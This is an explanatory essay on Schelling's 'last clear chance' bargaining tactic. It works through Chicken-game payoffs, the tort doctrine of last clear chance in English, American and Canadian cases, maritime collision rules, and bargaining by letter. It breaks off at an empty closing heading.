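# Last clear chance: becoming unreachable so that the other side must avert the collision

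## How being unreachable can force the other side to give way

Two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The first driver is going too fast to stop before the bridge. The second driver can see this and still has room to brake. Neither wants a crash, but only the second driver can now prevent one, so the second driver waits and the first crosses.

The American economist Thomas Schelling saw a general bargaining tactic in encounters of this kind. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) treated wage negotiations, tariff talks, nuclear threats and taking the right of way from a taxi as instances of one subject. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which includes the essay as a chapter, borrowed a name for the tactic from accident law, where "last clear chance" places responsibility on whoever could still have prevented an accident. Schelling wrote that a commitment gives the other party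 the last clear chance to decide the outcome, "in a manner that he fully appreciates". For example, if one driver speeds up so as to be unable to stop, the other has to yield once he realises it. According to *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), the advantage in strategy often goes to the party that has left the last clear chance to its opponent.

The last clear chance is the final opportunity to avert a disaster, one that one party still has and the other has lost. A commitment is a step that removes a party's own option of backing down or attaches a heavy penalty to it. A party is unreachable when it cannot receive messages or see what the other side does, whether by choice or not. People have tried to shift the last clear chance to the other side in many ways, from cutting a telephone line to burning a bridge behind an army. These methods do not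 all work in the same way, and a small game helps to show why.

### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, A and B, head towards each other, and each either yields or goes straight. Each would like the other to yield, but both would rather yield than collide. The numbers below are payoffs, with A's listed first, and higher is better.

| | B yields | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
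| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver's best choice is the opposite of the other's. If B yields, A does better by going straight (4 against 3); if B goes straight, A does better by yielding (2 against 0). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, or outcomes in which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. In each, one driver goes straight and the other yields, and the payoffs favour neither equilibrium over the other. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a game with the same structure, in which two people find something valuable and each either claims it or defers. Tradition, legislation or a recognised leader can settle which of them everyone expects to claim it, and Myerson reads the result as a model of ownership. A priority sign at a narrow bridge similarly settles which driver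 is expected to go first.

When there is no sign and neither driver can see the other, their positions are symmetric, which leaves a third equilibrium in which both choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that B goes straight. If A yields, A expects 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, which is 3 − *p*. If A goes straight, A expects 4(1 − *p*) + 0, which is 4 − 4*p*. A will choose at random only if these expected payoffs are equal, which happens when *p* is 1/3. The same reasoning holds for B, so each goes straight with probability 1/3, they collide with probability 1/9, and each expects a payoff of 8/3, or about 2.67.

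A driver gains 1 by going straight against someone who yields, and loses 2 by going straight against someone who also goes straight. The probability of going straight is the gain divided by the gain plus the loss, which here is 1/3. Other numbers give very different results. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, works through an international crisis in which winning is worth 1, backing down alone −1, the status quo 0 and war −5. The gain is then 1 and the loss 4, so each side escalates with probability 1/5 and war follows 4 percent of the time. In Myerson's game, the prize is worth 9 and a clash means a loss of only 1, so each party claims with probability 9/10 and they clash 81 percent of the time.

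### Who sees whom

Now suppose that B can see what A does, A still cannot see B, and A's choice is irrevocable. If A has gone straight, B gets 2 by yielding and 0 by going straight, so B yields. If A has yielded, B gets 3 by yielding and 4 by going straight, so B goes straight. A can work this out in advance, so A goes straight and gets 4, rather than yielding and getting 2, and B yields.

| Who sees the other's final choice | What happens | A expects | B expects | Chance of collision |
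|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Each goes straight with probability 1/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 1/9 |
| Only B | A goes straight, B yields | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Only A | B goes straight, A yields | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The driver with the better view does worse. When B can see A's choice, B scores 2/3 of a point less than when neither can see, and A gains twice that amount. Their combined score rises from 5⅓ to 6 because they no longer collide, but B would still prefer not to have looked. Both drivers therefore have a reason to become unreachable, and if both succeed, they return to the scores in the first row of the table.

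In the second row, A has a first-mover advantage, the gain from making a choice that the other side sees and must adapt to. Only B can adapt, and it must, so being blind while remaining visible amounts to moving first. Schelling makes the same point about commitment, treating the power to commit oneself in such a game as equivalent to having the first move.

Deciding first matters little if the other side cannot find out. If A decided an hour ago to go straight but B cannot know this, B's decision cannot depend on A's, and standard theory treats the two as choosing at the same moment. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) adds that people may reason differently. Someone who moves first may think that the other player will anticipate the move and respond accordingly, even without seeing it. A driver who thought this way might go straight simply because they had decided first, which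 is safe only if the other driver thinks the same way.

There is also some dispute about whether the tactic works when B sees A imperfectly. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023) recounts a result that the economist Kyle Bagwell published in 1995. If the second player's view of the first player's move contains even a small error, the second player may stop trusting the signal, and the game reverts to one without observation. In Chicken, a reputation for giving way can therefore defeat a real commitment. If B is sure that A always yields, B will assume it has misread A's move when it sees A going straight, and will go straight as well. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) returns to Bagwell's question for two firms that choose their output one after the other, and finds that the first mover keeps an advantage if the noise is small enough. Firms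 choosing quantities are quite different from drivers with two options, but the result suggests that the tactic can still work when B's view is slightly imperfect.

### Committed, unreachable, unable to stop, or unaware

The driver who wins may be committed, unreachable, unable to stop or unaware of the danger. Each of these can be true without the others, although they are easy to confuse.

A person can be committed while still able to hear the other side. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, so a seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer is still physically able to pay more, so the commitment holds only if the penalty is large enough. In the Chicken game above, a driver facing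 an oncoming car gets 2 by yielding and 0 by going straight, so a fine for yielding must exceed 2 to commit the driver to going straight. If the fine were 1, B could go straight and count on A to swerve and pay it. The seller of the house could also undo the commitment by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

A driver whose brakes have failed needs no penalty to deter them from stopping, because they cannot stop. Shouting at this driver will not help, even though they may see and hear everything. Deliberately losing control, such as by speeding up until it is too late to stop, is self-imposed incapacity, which Schelling counts as one form of commitment. Accidental brake failure puts the other driver in the same position. On Schelling's reasoning, a player whose options are already limited in the right way wins without making a move.

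A driver who doesn't know that another car is coming will go straight because there seems to be no reason to do anything else. Schelling notes that such genuine ignorance can be an advantage if the opponent recognises it and takes it into account. But if the driver is reachable, the advantage lasts only until someone sounds a horn. A driver can also be unreachable without being ignorant, by choosing to look the other way despite knowing that a car is coming.

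That leaves unreachability, which most closely resembles commitment but does not by itself commit anyone. Suppose A puts on a blindfold in full view of B but keeps both hands on the wheel and a foot near the brake. A can still yield. B now knows that A will not respond to anything B does, but still does not know what A will do. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice, and each has an expected payoff of 8/3.

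The blindfold still helps A. If A could see, B could throw the steering wheel out of the window, and A would have to yield and settle for 2. A blindfolded A cannot react to this, so B would only lose the ability to swerve. Being unreachable therefore protects A from B's commitment and raises A's expected payoff from 2 to 8/3. To get 4, A also has to commit irrevocably to going straight and let B see it.

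Schelling gives an example in which the two steps come close together. A husband and wife are arguing by telephone about where to meet for dinner, and the wife wins by announcing where she is going and hanging up. Her husband now knows where she will be and can't reply with an announcement of his own. If she had hung up without naming a place, neither would have known where to go.

Unreachability also has to come early enough. Schelling observes that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender is already committed to the threat. The sender must also know that the message will not get through. Otherwise, the sender may make the threat, receive no response, and then have to carry it out, which would hurt both sides. Schelling therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to catch no one's eye and to act as if they could not tell the rioters apart, so that the crowd sees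 its threats are not getting through.

### When the tactic works

For one side's incapacity to make the other give way, four conditions have to hold:

1. The other side can still avert the disaster.
2. It prefers yielding to disaster.
3. It learns of the incapacity in time.
4. It believes that the incapacity is real.

Whether the other side can still act depends partly on timing. *The Art of Commitment* discusses protesters who lie down in front of bulldozers. While a protester can still roll aside, the operator may keep going, expecting the protester to move. The threat becomes fully credible once the machine can stop more quickly than the person can get out of the way, because then only the operator can prevent bloodshed. If the bulldozer comes so close that it cannot stop in time either, the tactic has failed. Slantchev concludes that, for states, leaving the final decision to an opponent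 who has already given up the ability to retreat leads to disaster. This is the reason for the old military advice, which Schelling traces to Xenophon and Sun Tzu, to leave an enemy a way of escape.

An opponent may have a way out and still refuse to take it. If yielding were worth −1 to B instead of 2, B would rather collide, and A's inability to stop would only guarantee the crash. In Slantchev's stylised account of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a US attack on the missile sites would have left the next move to the Soviet Union, which would have lost more by failing to respond than by fighting a limited engagement. A blockade also left the next move to the Soviet Union, but made holding back its better choice. Spite can also lead an opponent to refuse in everyday bargaining. Schelling concedes that an enraged seller might refuse the $16,000 and keep the house.

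The other side must learn of the commitment in time. A commitment it never hears about is, in Schelling's words, "a needless surrender of flexibility". In Chicken it is worse, because a driver who cannot stop will hit an opponent who doesn't know this and goes straight. Learning of the commitment too late doesn't help either. If B needs fifty metres to stop and notices A's failed brakes at thirty, B's last clear chance passed before B knew about it.

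B can have reason to yield without being certain that A cannot stop. Suppose B thinks that A cannot stop with probability *q*, and that A will yield otherwise. By the same arithmetic as before, B expects 3 − *q* from yielding and 4 − 4*q* from going straight, so B should yield whenever *q* is greater than 1/3. The threshold is 1/5 with Slantchev's payoffs and 9/10 with Myerson's. The worse the collision is relative to the prize, the lower the probability needed to make B yield, which is also why threats that carry only a chance of disaster can work.

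Even a low threshold can be hard to reach, because everyone who would like the right of way has a reason to claim that their brakes have failed. Schelling argues that true things are easier to prove than false ones, so the surest way to persuade an opponent that one cannot back down is to make it true. This helps only if the opponent accepts the proof. Slantchev gives the example of an American president who has left approval of an agreement to a more hawkish Congress and is negotiating with a leader used to totalitarian government. That leader may not believe that a legislature can bind a president, and may hold out for concessions the president no longer has the power to make.

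## The law of the last clear chance

The phrase "last clear chance" comes from lawsuits in which both sides had been careless. In *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), Forrester had put a pole in the road beside his house while making repairs. Butterfield, riding fast at about eight in the evening, hit the pole and fell from his horse. A witness said there was still enough light to see 100 yards. The trial judge told the jury to find for Forrester if a careful rider could have avoided the pole and Butterfield had not been careful. The jury did so, and the Court of King's Bench upheld the verdict, reasoning that Forrester's fault did not excuse Butterfield from looking after himself. Under this rule, known as contributory negligence, a careless claimant recovered nothing, even if the defendant had been far more careless.

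In *Davies v Mann* (1842), Davies had tied his donkey's front feet together and left it to graze on a public highway, where Mann's servant drove a wagon into it at a "smartish pace" and killed it. The Court of Exchequer let Davies recover damages despite his carelessness because the driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care. One of the judges reasoned that otherwise people could excuse themselves for driving over goods left in the road, or even over a man asleep there.

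In both decisions, which seem to conflict, the losing side was the one that could still have prevented the accident. Butterfield could have steered round a pole, and Mann's servant could have slowed down for a donkey that could not get out of the way. In *Last Clear Chance* (1938), the American law professor Fleming James pointed out that in the first English decisions against careless claimants, between 1798 and 1810, the claimant's carelessness had come after the defendant's. He connected both lines of cases to an older principle that claimants could not recover for harm directly caused by their own acts.

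The judges in *Davies* did not state a rule about last chances. *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse* (Abraham and White, 2025) recounts how later writers read one into the case. William Wills proposed in 1886 that whoever had the last clear opportunity to avoid an accident should be solely responsible for it, and later justified this by calling that person its main cause. Critics replied that an accident caused by two careless people has two causes. By 1908, Francis Bohlen was describing the choice of the last wrongdoer as arbitrary, a matter of policy rather than causation.

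### What the other side knew

American courts came to distinguish claimants who could not escape from claimants who were not paying attention. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, allows a helpless claimant to recover if the defendant knew of the danger, or would have known by keeping a proper lookout, and then carelessly failed to prevent the harm. An inattentive claimant, who could still have escaped by looking up, must also show that the defendant actually knew of the claimant's situation and had reason to realise the claimant was not paying attention.

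These rules resemble the conditions under which incapacity makes an opponent yield, since in both cases the other side must have had time to act and some way of knowing that it needed to. But a court can also hold drivers responsible for a danger they should have noticed, even though they can only yield to one they did notice. James found that some courts, including New York's, limited the doctrine to "discovered peril", so a defendant who had not seen the claimant escaped liability under it. This gave drivers a perverse reason not to look. Other courts also counted what a driver should have seen, so looking away was no defence there.

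Being unable to hear a warning did not automatically shift responsibility to the other side. *Kerr v Connecticut Co.* (1928) concerned a man with very poor hearing walking home at night along a road without pavements. According to LexPlug's *Kerr v. Connecticut Co*, the court required people with a known disability to take extra precautions when putting themselves in a dangerous position. The last clear chance doctrine could help such a person only if the defendant became aware that the person was in danger and unable to escape while it was still practical to prevent the injury.

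### The tram that could not stop

*British Columbia Electric Railway v Loach* raised a harder problem, because the defendant had lost its last chance through its own earlier negligence. Benjamin Sands was riding in a cart that went onto a level crossing, and nobody in it had looked properly for a tram. The motorman saw the horses when he was 400 feet away and braked at once. A sound brake should have stopped the tram within 300 feet, but the company had sent it out that morning with a defective one. The tram ran through the crossing and killed Sands. The jury found that Sands had been negligent and that the tram had been going too fast.

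By the time the motorman saw the cart, he could no longer prevent the collision, whereas Sands could have avoided it by looking before the cart reached the rails. Applied literally, the last-chance rule would therefore have favoured the company. The Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, nevertheless held the company liable in July 1915, in a decision reported the following year. Lord Sumner explained that the company would otherwise be better off with a bad brake and a good motorman than with a good brake and a careless motorman. The company could not use the brake's failure as a defence when its own negligence had caused it.

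The catchwords in ICLR's *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited Appellants, and Loach Respondent* (1915) include "Continuing Negligence of Defendant". A later Supreme Court of Canada headnote uses "disabling negligence" for carelessness that comes before the claimant's own but continues to have effects after it. *Cook v Teh*, a Canadian motoring case, raised the same issue. In a passage quoted by the legal research company Alexi, Mr Justice Anderson refused to excuse a driver who had created a danger he could not escape, even if the claimant could have avoided the accident by keeping a proper lookout.

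Under *Loach*, someone who deliberately gives up the ability to stop cannot use that incapacity as a defence after a crash. However, Sands did not know that the tram was coming too fast to stop, so its incapacity could not have influenced him. Schelling's driver makes sure that the other driver knows he cannot stop, and if the tactic works, there is no crash and therefore no lawsuit.

### Can damages defeat the tactic?

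The game of Chicken, with the same payoffs as before, shows when the prospect of a lawsuit would matter. Suppose A deliberately drives too fast to stop and B sees this in time. Suppose also that each driver loses 3 in a collision, compared with both yielding, and that money can make up for the loss.

| Who pays after a collision | B's payoff from yielding | B's payoff from going straight | What B does | A's payoff |
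|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bears their own loss | 2 | 0 | Yields | 4 |
| A pays all of B's loss | 2 | 3 | Goes straight | −3 |
| They share the losses, with B one quarter to blame | 2 | 1.5 | Yields | 4 |
| B pays all of A's loss | 2 | −3 | Yields | 4 |

Making A fully liable removes A's gain from the tactic only because B would then rather be hit and compensated than give way. A can foresee this, so A has no reason to speed up. But in practice, few people would accept a serious injury in exchange for damages, and a court would be unlikely to treat B as blameless for driving into a car that B knew could not stop.

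Even a small share of the blame makes B yield again. If B is one quarter responsible, B recovers three quarters of their own loss, or 2.25, and pays a quarter of A's, or 0.75. That leaves B with 1.5, which is less than the 2 from yielding. B does better by yielding whenever their share is more than one sixth. When B yields, A gets the right of way and pays nothing, because there is no collision.

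The last row applies the reasoning of *Davies* to A, who was at fault but could no longer stop, so B must pay for A's loss as well as bear their own. This strengthens the tactic, because B now yields if the probability that A cannot stop exceeds 1/6, rather than 1/3. A real court might well refuse to help someone who had endangered themselves on purpose, since the doctrine was meant for negligent claimants, but that refusal would also come only after a crash.

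A fine for driving too fast to stop, whether or not anyone is hurt, can make the tactic unprofitable. If A wins by becoming unable to stop, A's payoff is 4, compared with an expected 8/3 when neither driver sees the other's choice. A fine that is certain to be imposed must therefore exceed the difference, 4/3. If the police catch only one such driver in ten, the fine must exceed about 13.3, ten times as much.

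### The fully insured driver

In a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling suggests that the "formal solution" to the right-of-way problem may be that the first driver to become fully and visibly insured against all contingencies wins. That driver has no reason to avoid a crash, so the other has to yield. The other driver cannot then buy the same policy, because no company would sell it once the first driver had one.

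In the Chicken game, suppose an insurance policy raises A's payoff from a collision above the 2 that A gets from yielding. Going straight is then A's best choice whatever B does. B can work this out, so B yields and the insurer never has to pay. A second insurer that covered B could expect a claim, because A would have no reason to stop.

Schelling was at least partly joking, since he introduces his next example, unions that pool their strike funds, with "More seriously". Pooling makes a strike less costly for each union and so reduces its visible incentive to avoid one. A motor policy does much less to reduce a driver's incentive to avoid a collision, because money cannot undo a death and insurers commonly refuse to cover deliberate collisions. But ordinary liability insurance does weaken the threat of damages. If A's insurer would pay B, A no longer bears the −3 in the table, apart from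 any excess or higher premiums.

### Accidents as a sequence of choices

Economists studying accident law have considered the same problem. If the second person to act must make up for the first person's carelessness, the first has less reason to be careful. But if the second person has no duty to respond, some easily preventable accidents will happen.

Shavell's *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* (1982, published in a journal in 1983) analyses accidents in which one person acts first, taking into account how the second will respond. Shavell found that liability rules lead both to behave in the best way for society if the second person acts optimally when, and only when, the first has done so. A careless first person then cannot count on the second to avert the accident. The result may fail in an extension of the model.

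Full liability for A has a similar effect in the Chicken example, where B refuses to yield to a driver who has chosen to be unable to stop. This deters A as long as A has a choice. But if A's brakes fail by accident, the same refusal causes a crash that B could have prevented by accepting a payoff 1 lower than if both had yielded.

Donald Wittman proposed a way round this in 1981. Under his rule, a careless first party pays for the extra precautions the second must take and bears any remaining losses. If the second party fails to take them, it becomes liable for the first party's losses. In the Chicken game, B would yield and A would pay B 1, leaving both with 3, the same as if both had yielded. A's 3 is still slightly more than 8/3, so the payment would not quite remove the incentive to commit.

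Drivers who brake in time also have no injury to sue over, so Wittman looked to the criminal law, where a fine for speeding could reflect the cost that speeding imposes on everyone who has to react to it. One of his examples was *McKee v Malenfant*, a 1954 Canadian case in which someone had negligently left a truck standing on a highway. The court held the driver who ran into it liable because that driver had the last clear chance. A Lithuanian court reached the opposite result in a similar case, placing sole liability on a driver who had left an unlit combine harvester in the middle of the road.

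Dutch courts have gone further in requiring drivers to allow for other people's mistakes. In a case decided in 2000, a tram driver coming up behind a cyclist rang the bell twice and got no response. The driver assumed that the cyclist would go straight on, but the cyclist turned left without looking or signalling, and the tram hit him. The Dutch Supreme Court held the tram driver's side liable for at least half of the loss, because such a mistake was not so unlikely that the driver could ignore it. The cyclist's failure to respond did not shift the whole loss to the tram driver's side, but the driver still had to prepare for a sudden turn.

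### Sharing the damages

Juries sometimes wanted to divide the loss long before the law generally allowed it. James notes that in *Raisin v Mitchell* (1839) the jury awarded half of the claimant's loss and explained that there had been "faults on both sides". The defendant argued that this meant he should pay nothing, but the judge let the award stand. English courts still kept the all-or-nothing rule and used the last clear chance as an exception.

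In Britain, the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 replaced the complete bar with a reduction in damages according to the claimant's share of responsibility. The California Supreme Court made a similar change in *Li v Yellow Cab* (1975). Nga Li turned left across oncoming traffic, and a speeding taxi that had entered the junction on a yellow light hit her car. The trial court refused her damages because of her negligence. The Supreme Court replaced that rule with comparative negligence, under which each side bears the loss in proportion to its fault, and abolished last clear chance as a separate doctrine.

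Most American courts that have considered the question have also dropped the doctrine. Abraham and White explain that its purpose was to soften the complete bar, and that it is no longer needed once a jury can compare fault. Many states still bar claimants who were more to blame than the defendant. Keeping the doctrine there could have the odd result that a claimant 60 percent at fault recovers everything by showing that the defendant had the last chance, while one 40 percent at fault recovers only 60 percent. Courts in these states have generally abandoned the doctrine as well.

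Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still generally apply contributory negligence, with last clear chance as an exception. Since 2016, the District has let pedestrians and cyclists recover damages after collisions with motor vehicles unless they were more than half to blame.

The idea that the last person able to prevent harm should bear all of it remains common in another part of accident law. In most American states, a person who unreasonably ignores medical advice after an accident cannot recover damages for the additional harm this causes. At the 2022 meeting of the American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatements*, members voted 36 to 33 against replacing this complete bar with a comparison of fault. Abraham and White regard the bar as the mirror image of last clear chance and conclude that the courts have no consistent approach to wrongs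 committed one after another.

### The rule at sea

The international rules for preventing collisions at sea deal directly with what each ship must do before an accident. When two ships meet, the rules often require one to give way and the other, the "stand-on" ship, to keep its course and speed. Rule 17 then sets out how the stand-on ship's duties change as the danger grows:

1. It must initially keep its course and speed, so that the other crew can predict where it will be.
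2. It may manoeuvre to avoid a collision once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action.
3. It must do whatever will best help to avoid a collision once the ships are so close that the other ship can no longer prevent one by itself.

The last of these duties applies whatever the cause of the danger, so the other crew's bad behavior does not entitle a captain to insist on the right of way. But under Rule 17 the give-way ship must still keep clear. A crew that waits until it can no longer avoid a collision alone can force the stand-on ship to act, but it does not escape responsibility. Courts in most maritime countries divide collision damages according to fault, as U.S. courts have done since 1975.

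The rules class a ship as "not under command" if some exceptional circumstance, such as an engine failure, leaves it unable to manoeuvre. The ship shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, and most other ships must keep out of its way. A crew could not properly claim this status by switching off a working engine, but an approaching captain who sees the two red lights usually cannot check the reason for them and has to keep clear in either case.

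## Bargaining by letter when one side cannot receive replies

Two people haggling over a house face the same conflict as two drivers at a narrow bridge, except that the disaster is a failed sale. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $20,000 and the seller would accept as little as $14,000, so they have $6,000 to divide. If the buyer insists on $16,000 and the seller gives in, the buyer gains $4,000 and the seller $2,000. If the seller insists on $18,000 and the buyer gives in, the buyer gains $2,000 and the seller $4,000. If both give ground, they meet at $17,000 and gain $3,000 each. If neither does, there is no sale and neither gains anything. In thousands of dollars, these gains are the payoffs of the Chicken game.

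Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When each side knows the worst terms the other would accept, the first to make a binding offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. Schelling then has the two sides bargain by letter. An offer binds its author once signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives.

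Suppose the post takes two days and the buyer signs a binding offer of $16,000 on Monday, which the seller will read on Wednesday. If the seller signs a demand for $18,000 on Tuesday, the letters cross and neither side can accept the other's terms. The same happens if the seller signed on Sunday, because the buyer receives that letter on Tuesday, a day too late. The sale fails whenever the two sign less than two days apart, so each has to consider whether the other has already signed or is about to.

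Suppose the buyer goes to sea and cannot receive mail, and the seller knows this. A binding demand from the seller can no longer stop the buyer from signing, because the buyer will never read it, but the buyer's letter can still stop the seller. Schelling concludes that the advantage may well lie with the side the other knows is unreachable. The seller gains nothing by signing first and can be sure of avoiding a clash only by waiting for the mail.

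Schelling adds a qualification about people who pretend not to know that they are cut off. A buyer who knows that letters aren't arriving may hesitate to sign, since the seller could already have sent a binding demand, but a buyer who takes the silence to mean that no demand exists will sign without hesitating. If the seller believes the buyer is making this mistake, he has even more reason not to sign.

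The buyer must still give the seller a way to accept. A driver can yield without communicating, but a seller who gives in has to tell someone. In Schelling's example, a messenger solves this problem by carrying an offer with a time limit while the sender stays too far away to be consulted before it expires. The seller can accept through the messenger but cannot negotiate with the buyer.

The tactic is easier to time by telephone, because the husband in Schelling's dinner argument hears his wife's choice before she hangs up. The buyer at sea becomes unreachable before the offer arrives, which leaves time for the other side to make a rival commitment. Even by telephone, the tactic would fail if husband and wife named different restaurants at the same time and both hung up.

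Someone who likes things as they are doesn't need to make an offer. Schelling mentions a person who preserves the status quo by avoiding any discussion of alternatives, "even to the extent of simply turning off his hearing aid". Being unreachable is enough in this case, because the outcome without an agreement is the one they want.

### How sure the seller has to be

When a buyer makes a final offer and claims to be unreachable, the seller may suspect a bluff. Let *q* be the probability the seller assigns to the buyer really being out of reach. If the buyer is bluffing, the seller expects the buyer to back down and pay $18,000. Accepting the offer gives the seller a payoff of 2 in either case. Refusing it gives 4 if the buyer is bluffing and 0 if not, an average of 4(1 − *q*). The seller should therefore accept if *q* is greater than 1/2.

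The threshold is the gain from winning rather than yielding, divided by the gain from winning rather than ending in disaster. Here that is (4 − 2)/(4 − 0), or 1/2. In the driving case it was only 1/3, because a driver who yielded to someone who also yielded still got 3. The seller loses more by giving in unnecessarily, because accepting fixes the price at $16,000 even if the buyer was bluffing.

If the disaster is worth −100 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 2/104, or about 2 percent, so the seller would give in even to a buyer who was almost certainly bluffing. A buyer who offers less needs much stronger proof of being unreachable. An offer of $15,000 would leave the seller with only 1 and raise the threshold to 3/4, while an offer of $17,000 would lower it to 1/4.

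Bluffing also hurts buyers who really cannot be reached. Suppose one buyer in five is unreachable, the others can send identical letters, and a reachable buyer who does not bluff settles at $17,000. If every reachable buyer bluffed, only a fifth of the letters would be genuine, and sellers would refuse them all. If none bluffed, sellers would accept every letter, and a reachable buyer could then pay less than $17,000 by bluffing.

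In equilibrium, a quarter of the reachable buyers bluff, so half of the letters are genuine, and sellers accept half of all letters. A bluffer gets 4 half the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 3, which is the same as from ordinary haggling. Buyers who are truly unreachable lose half of their sales. If a failed sale were worth −100 to the seller, one genuine letter in five would be far more than enough to make sellers accept, so every reachable buyer would bluff and every seller would give in.

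### When both sides can cut themselves off

So far only the buyer could go to sea. Suppose both sides can now choose, simultaneously, whether to become unreachable and committed to their own price, and each immediately sees what the other has done. If only one side does it, the other gives in. If neither does, they are back in the original game, where each expects 8/3.

| | B stays reachable | B becomes unreachable and committed |
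|---|---|---|
| **A stays reachable** | 8/3, 8/3 | 2, 4 |
| **A becomes unreachable and committed** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken, played one step earlier. If the two sides have no cue as to which of them should cut itself off, both again choose at random in the symmetric equilibrium. Let *c* be the probability that B cuts itself off. A expects 4(1 − *c*) from cutting itself off and 2*c* + (8/3)(1 − *c*) from staying reachable. These are equal when *c* is 0.4, and A then expects 2.4.

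Both sides cut themselves off 16 percent of the time, which always leads to disaster. Both stay reachable 36 percent of the time, and a ninth of those cases, or 4 percent of all cases, also end in disaster. The total risk of disaster is 20 percent, up from 11 percent when neither side could use the tactic. Each side's expected payoff is a tenth lower, so both would be better off if the tactic did not exist.

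The loss is small in absolute terms when the disaster is terrible, because both sides become very cautious. With a disaster worth −100, each side cuts itself off only about 1 percent of the time. The risk of disaster still roughly doubles, from about 1 in 10,600 to 1 in 5,300.

These figures assume that cutting oneself off is irreversible and does not itself lower a side's payoff, that both sides know the payoffs, and that two reachable bargainers sometimes fail to agree. If reachable bargainers always compromised and got 3 each, the table would match the original game of Chicken. Each side would cut itself off a third of the time and expect a payoff of 8/3, and a ninth of sales would fail, whereas none would fail without the tactic.

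The risk disappears if one side can visibly act first. That side commits and gets 4, while the other stays reachable and gets 2. But this gives both sides a reason to hurry, possibly before they know enough to choose a sensible demand. Schelling warns that a commitment can go beyond what the other side can concede. If the seller's real minimum were $17,000 instead of $14,000, a binding offer of $16,000 would prevent the sale.

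Acting first can also be a disadvantage under other bargaining rules. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea study two people who take turns making offers and lose something with each round of delay. In the standard version, whoever makes the first offer does better. Miettinen and Perea let both sides visibly commit to a minimum share before each round, and find that the advantage passes to the responder. The responder can demand the largest share that the proposer would still accept rather than wait a round and become the responder. If a share is worth 10 percent less after each round, the responder gets about 53 percent.

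Both sides could instead agree to stay reachable, but each would gain by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. Schelling suggests that negotiators who commit themselves by staking their reputations in public can agree to bargain in secret if both fear a stalemate, which removes the audience that makes such commitments binding. He also points out that a mediator can compare two offers and announce whether they are compatible without revealing either. If the buyer and seller sent their figures to a mediator before signing anything, it would not matter that their letters crossed.

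In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) reach a similar result for negotiators who can choose how much to demand. If making a binding commitment slightly reduces a negotiator's payoff, the only symmetric equilibrium leads to disagreement with high probability. In the only two equilibria without randomisation, one side takes everything. Side payments do not help, and they conclude that the workable alternative to conflict is for one side to have authority over the other.

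### Commitments that may not hold

Real negotiators are rarely sure that they can keep a commitment. A union leader may promise the members a large pay rise without knowing how angry they would be about a smaller one. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) built this uncertainty into the first formal model of Schelling's idea. Dutta explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) that each side in Crawford's model makes a demand and only then learns, privately, how much it would lose by backing down, so two rational negotiators can both end up stuck with incompatible demands.

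Surprisingly, disagreement is harder to rule out when commitments are unlikely to hold. Dutta simplifies the model by letting both sides learn who is stuck before either decides whether to concede. Return to the $6,000 and suppose that both sides initially ask for half. Each has a 20 percent chance of being unable to back down if their demands conflict. The buyer now considers asking for almost everything:

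- There is a 16 percent chance that only the buyer is stuck. The seller gives in and the buyer gets nearly 6.
- There is a 4 percent chance that both are stuck and the sale fails.
- There is an 80 percent chance that the buyer is free to back down, accept the seller's terms and get at least 3.

The buyer can expect about 3.36, more than the 3 from asking for half. If the chance of getting stuck were 60 percent, the greedy demand could yield as little as 2.64. Dutta proves that when the chance of getting stuck is below one half, every equilibrium includes some risk of disagreement. An equilibrium with that risk also exists at higher probabilities.

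Ellingsen and Miettinen returned to the subject in a 2008 article, which Dutta compares with Crawford's. In their version, both sides demand everything, and chance alone decides whether an attempt at commitment succeeds. Suppose each person has an even chance of making a commitment stick, and they split the $6,000 equally if neither succeeds. Trying to commit raises a person's expected gain from $1,500 to $2,250 if the other is also trying, and from $3,000 to $4,500 if the other is not. Both therefore try, the sale fails a quarter of the time, and each expects $2,250 instead of the $3,000 they would get if neither tried.

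A side can gain from making a rival commitment only if its opponent's commitment might fail. Unreliable commitments can therefore lead to conflict that a perfectly reliable one would prevent.

Dutta argues that these models leave out an important reason for restraint. If the buyer asks for more, the seller gains less by conceding and is more likely to hold firm. Dutta therefore lets the cost of backing down take any value in a continuous range, and both sides observe it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. If both face the same cost, they always reach agreement. If their costs are independent, they still always reach agreement as long as high costs are likely enough, and an equal split becomes an equilibrium.

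Dutta gives the example of the Indian activist Anna Hazare, who was in dispute with the government over an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides made their demands, neither knew which way public opinion would go. Hazare attracted enormous support and would have lost credibility with his supporters by retreating. Everyone could see from the rallies and opinion polls that the government had less to lose, and it backed down.

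In Dutta's later model, from *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. Their ability to commit still affects how they divide the gains, even though neither has to endure a stalemate to prove it.

### When the other side may misread the commitment

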